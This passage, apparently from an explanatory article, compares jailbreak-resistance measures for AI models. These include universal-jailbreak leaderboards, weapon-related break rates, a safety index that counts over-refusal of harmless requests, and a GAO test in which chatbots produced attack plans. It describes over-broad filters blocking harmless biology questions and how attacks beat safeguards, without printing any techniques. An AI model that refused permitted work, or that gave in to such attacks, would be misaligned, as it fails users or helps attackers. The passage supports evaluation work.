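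A more important limitation is that the researchers left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's replies, because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. One such attack, UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, beat classifiers protecting Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The two perfect scores therefore show strong resistance to ready-made attacks but give little evidence about adaptive ones.

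Fable 5's score also dates from when its filter still blocked almost all biology questions. Every request in the test was harmful, so the test didn't penalise blocking harmless ones. The filter's wide margin probably doesn't fully explain the score, because the older Claude Opus 4.8 had no universal jailbreaks in the same kind of test, and Anthropic had given earlier models a much smaller margin.

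A newer version of a model doesn't always improve in every area. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker.

### Break rates and a safety score

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more recent models and measures how often a single attempt succeeds. The firm keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. It combines single-turn and multi-turn attacks in one rate for each kind of weapon:

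| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low, but attackers can try many times. At 2.9% per attempt, 24 independent attempts would give them about an even chance of succeeding at least once, though real attempts are not fully independent.

Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions. In one held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 157,308 of those messages (2.8%) succeeded. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate was 0.3% for the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% for the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Every message counts as an attempt, so a conversation that succeeds on the tenth message is recorded as nine failures and one success.

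The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced a third measure, the Safety Index, on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. If it counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would get the top score. The index draws on four public tests and a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement, such as political bias.

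| Measurement | What it measures | Attacks | Are harmless requests counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Leaderboard | The cost of finding one technique that works on at least 75% of requests in an area | Fixed combinations of mostly public techniques | No |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker (weapons tests) | The chance that a single attempt succeeds | Single-turn and multi-turn attacks | No |
| Safety Index | Refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones | Harmful requests, some with common jailbreak techniques | Yes |

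### Why the rankings may differ

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose 3% of attempts to jailbreak the shop's first chatbot succeed, each with a different wording that happened to work. A second chatbot resists everything except one trick, which works on every product. If few people know the trick, the second chatbot will have the lower break rate, but it is the only one with a universal jailbreak.

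How models rank can also depend on the mix of single-turn and multi-turn attacks that testers choose. Conley and Chang found that single prompts succeeded 2.2% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% on GPT-5.4, but in longer conversations the rates were 11.2% and 24.7%. Newer models have since replaced both.

A model's settings also affect how well it resists jailbreaks. In the same study, multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded about 45 percentage points less often with reasoning mode on. Timm and colleagues tested every model at a high reasoning level, except in the first stage, where they tested the two strongest at a medium level. People who use a faster, cheaper setting may therefore get a less resistant model than the leaderboard suggests.

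Counting harmless requests can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose a safety score gives refusals of harmful requests twice the weight of answers to harmless ones. The first model refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones, so it scores (2 × 99 + 70) ÷ 3, or about 89. The second refuses 93% and answers 95%, so it scores (2 × 93 + 95) ÷ 3, or about 94. A test that used only harmful requests would put the first model ahead. A wide safety margin like Fable 5's helps in such a test but lowers the score in an index that includes harmless requests.

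The tests also differ in how much of a company's protection they include. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, where extra filters may be running. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, because an attacker who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. Both setups are realistic, but the index therefore compares closed models plus any extra filters with open-weight models alone.

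None of these measures accounts for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), investigators got a feasible plan for a serious attack from each of the four in under 12 hours. GAO concealed which platform produced which plan, so its results can't be used to rank the platforms.

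GAO's findings are compatible with the perfect scores in July. GAO tested earlier versions and needed only one usable plan from each platform, whereas Timm and colleagues looked for a single technique that worked on most requests. GAO's test is more realistic for a person planning one attack. A universal jailbreak matters more to someone who needs help with many steps or wants to share the method with others.

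### Anthropic pauses new releases

Anthropic's safeguards did as well as any in these tests, but the company has decided that they aren't good enough for its next models. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it can improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

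A classifier that was adequate for one model can be inadequate for the next, even if it misses no more attacks, because each miss can do more harm. In the Log4Shell example, severity falls as other tools catch up. Severity rises when a company releases a model that is ahead of every other tool, and a jailbreak that rates CJS-0 on today's model could rate much higher on its successor.
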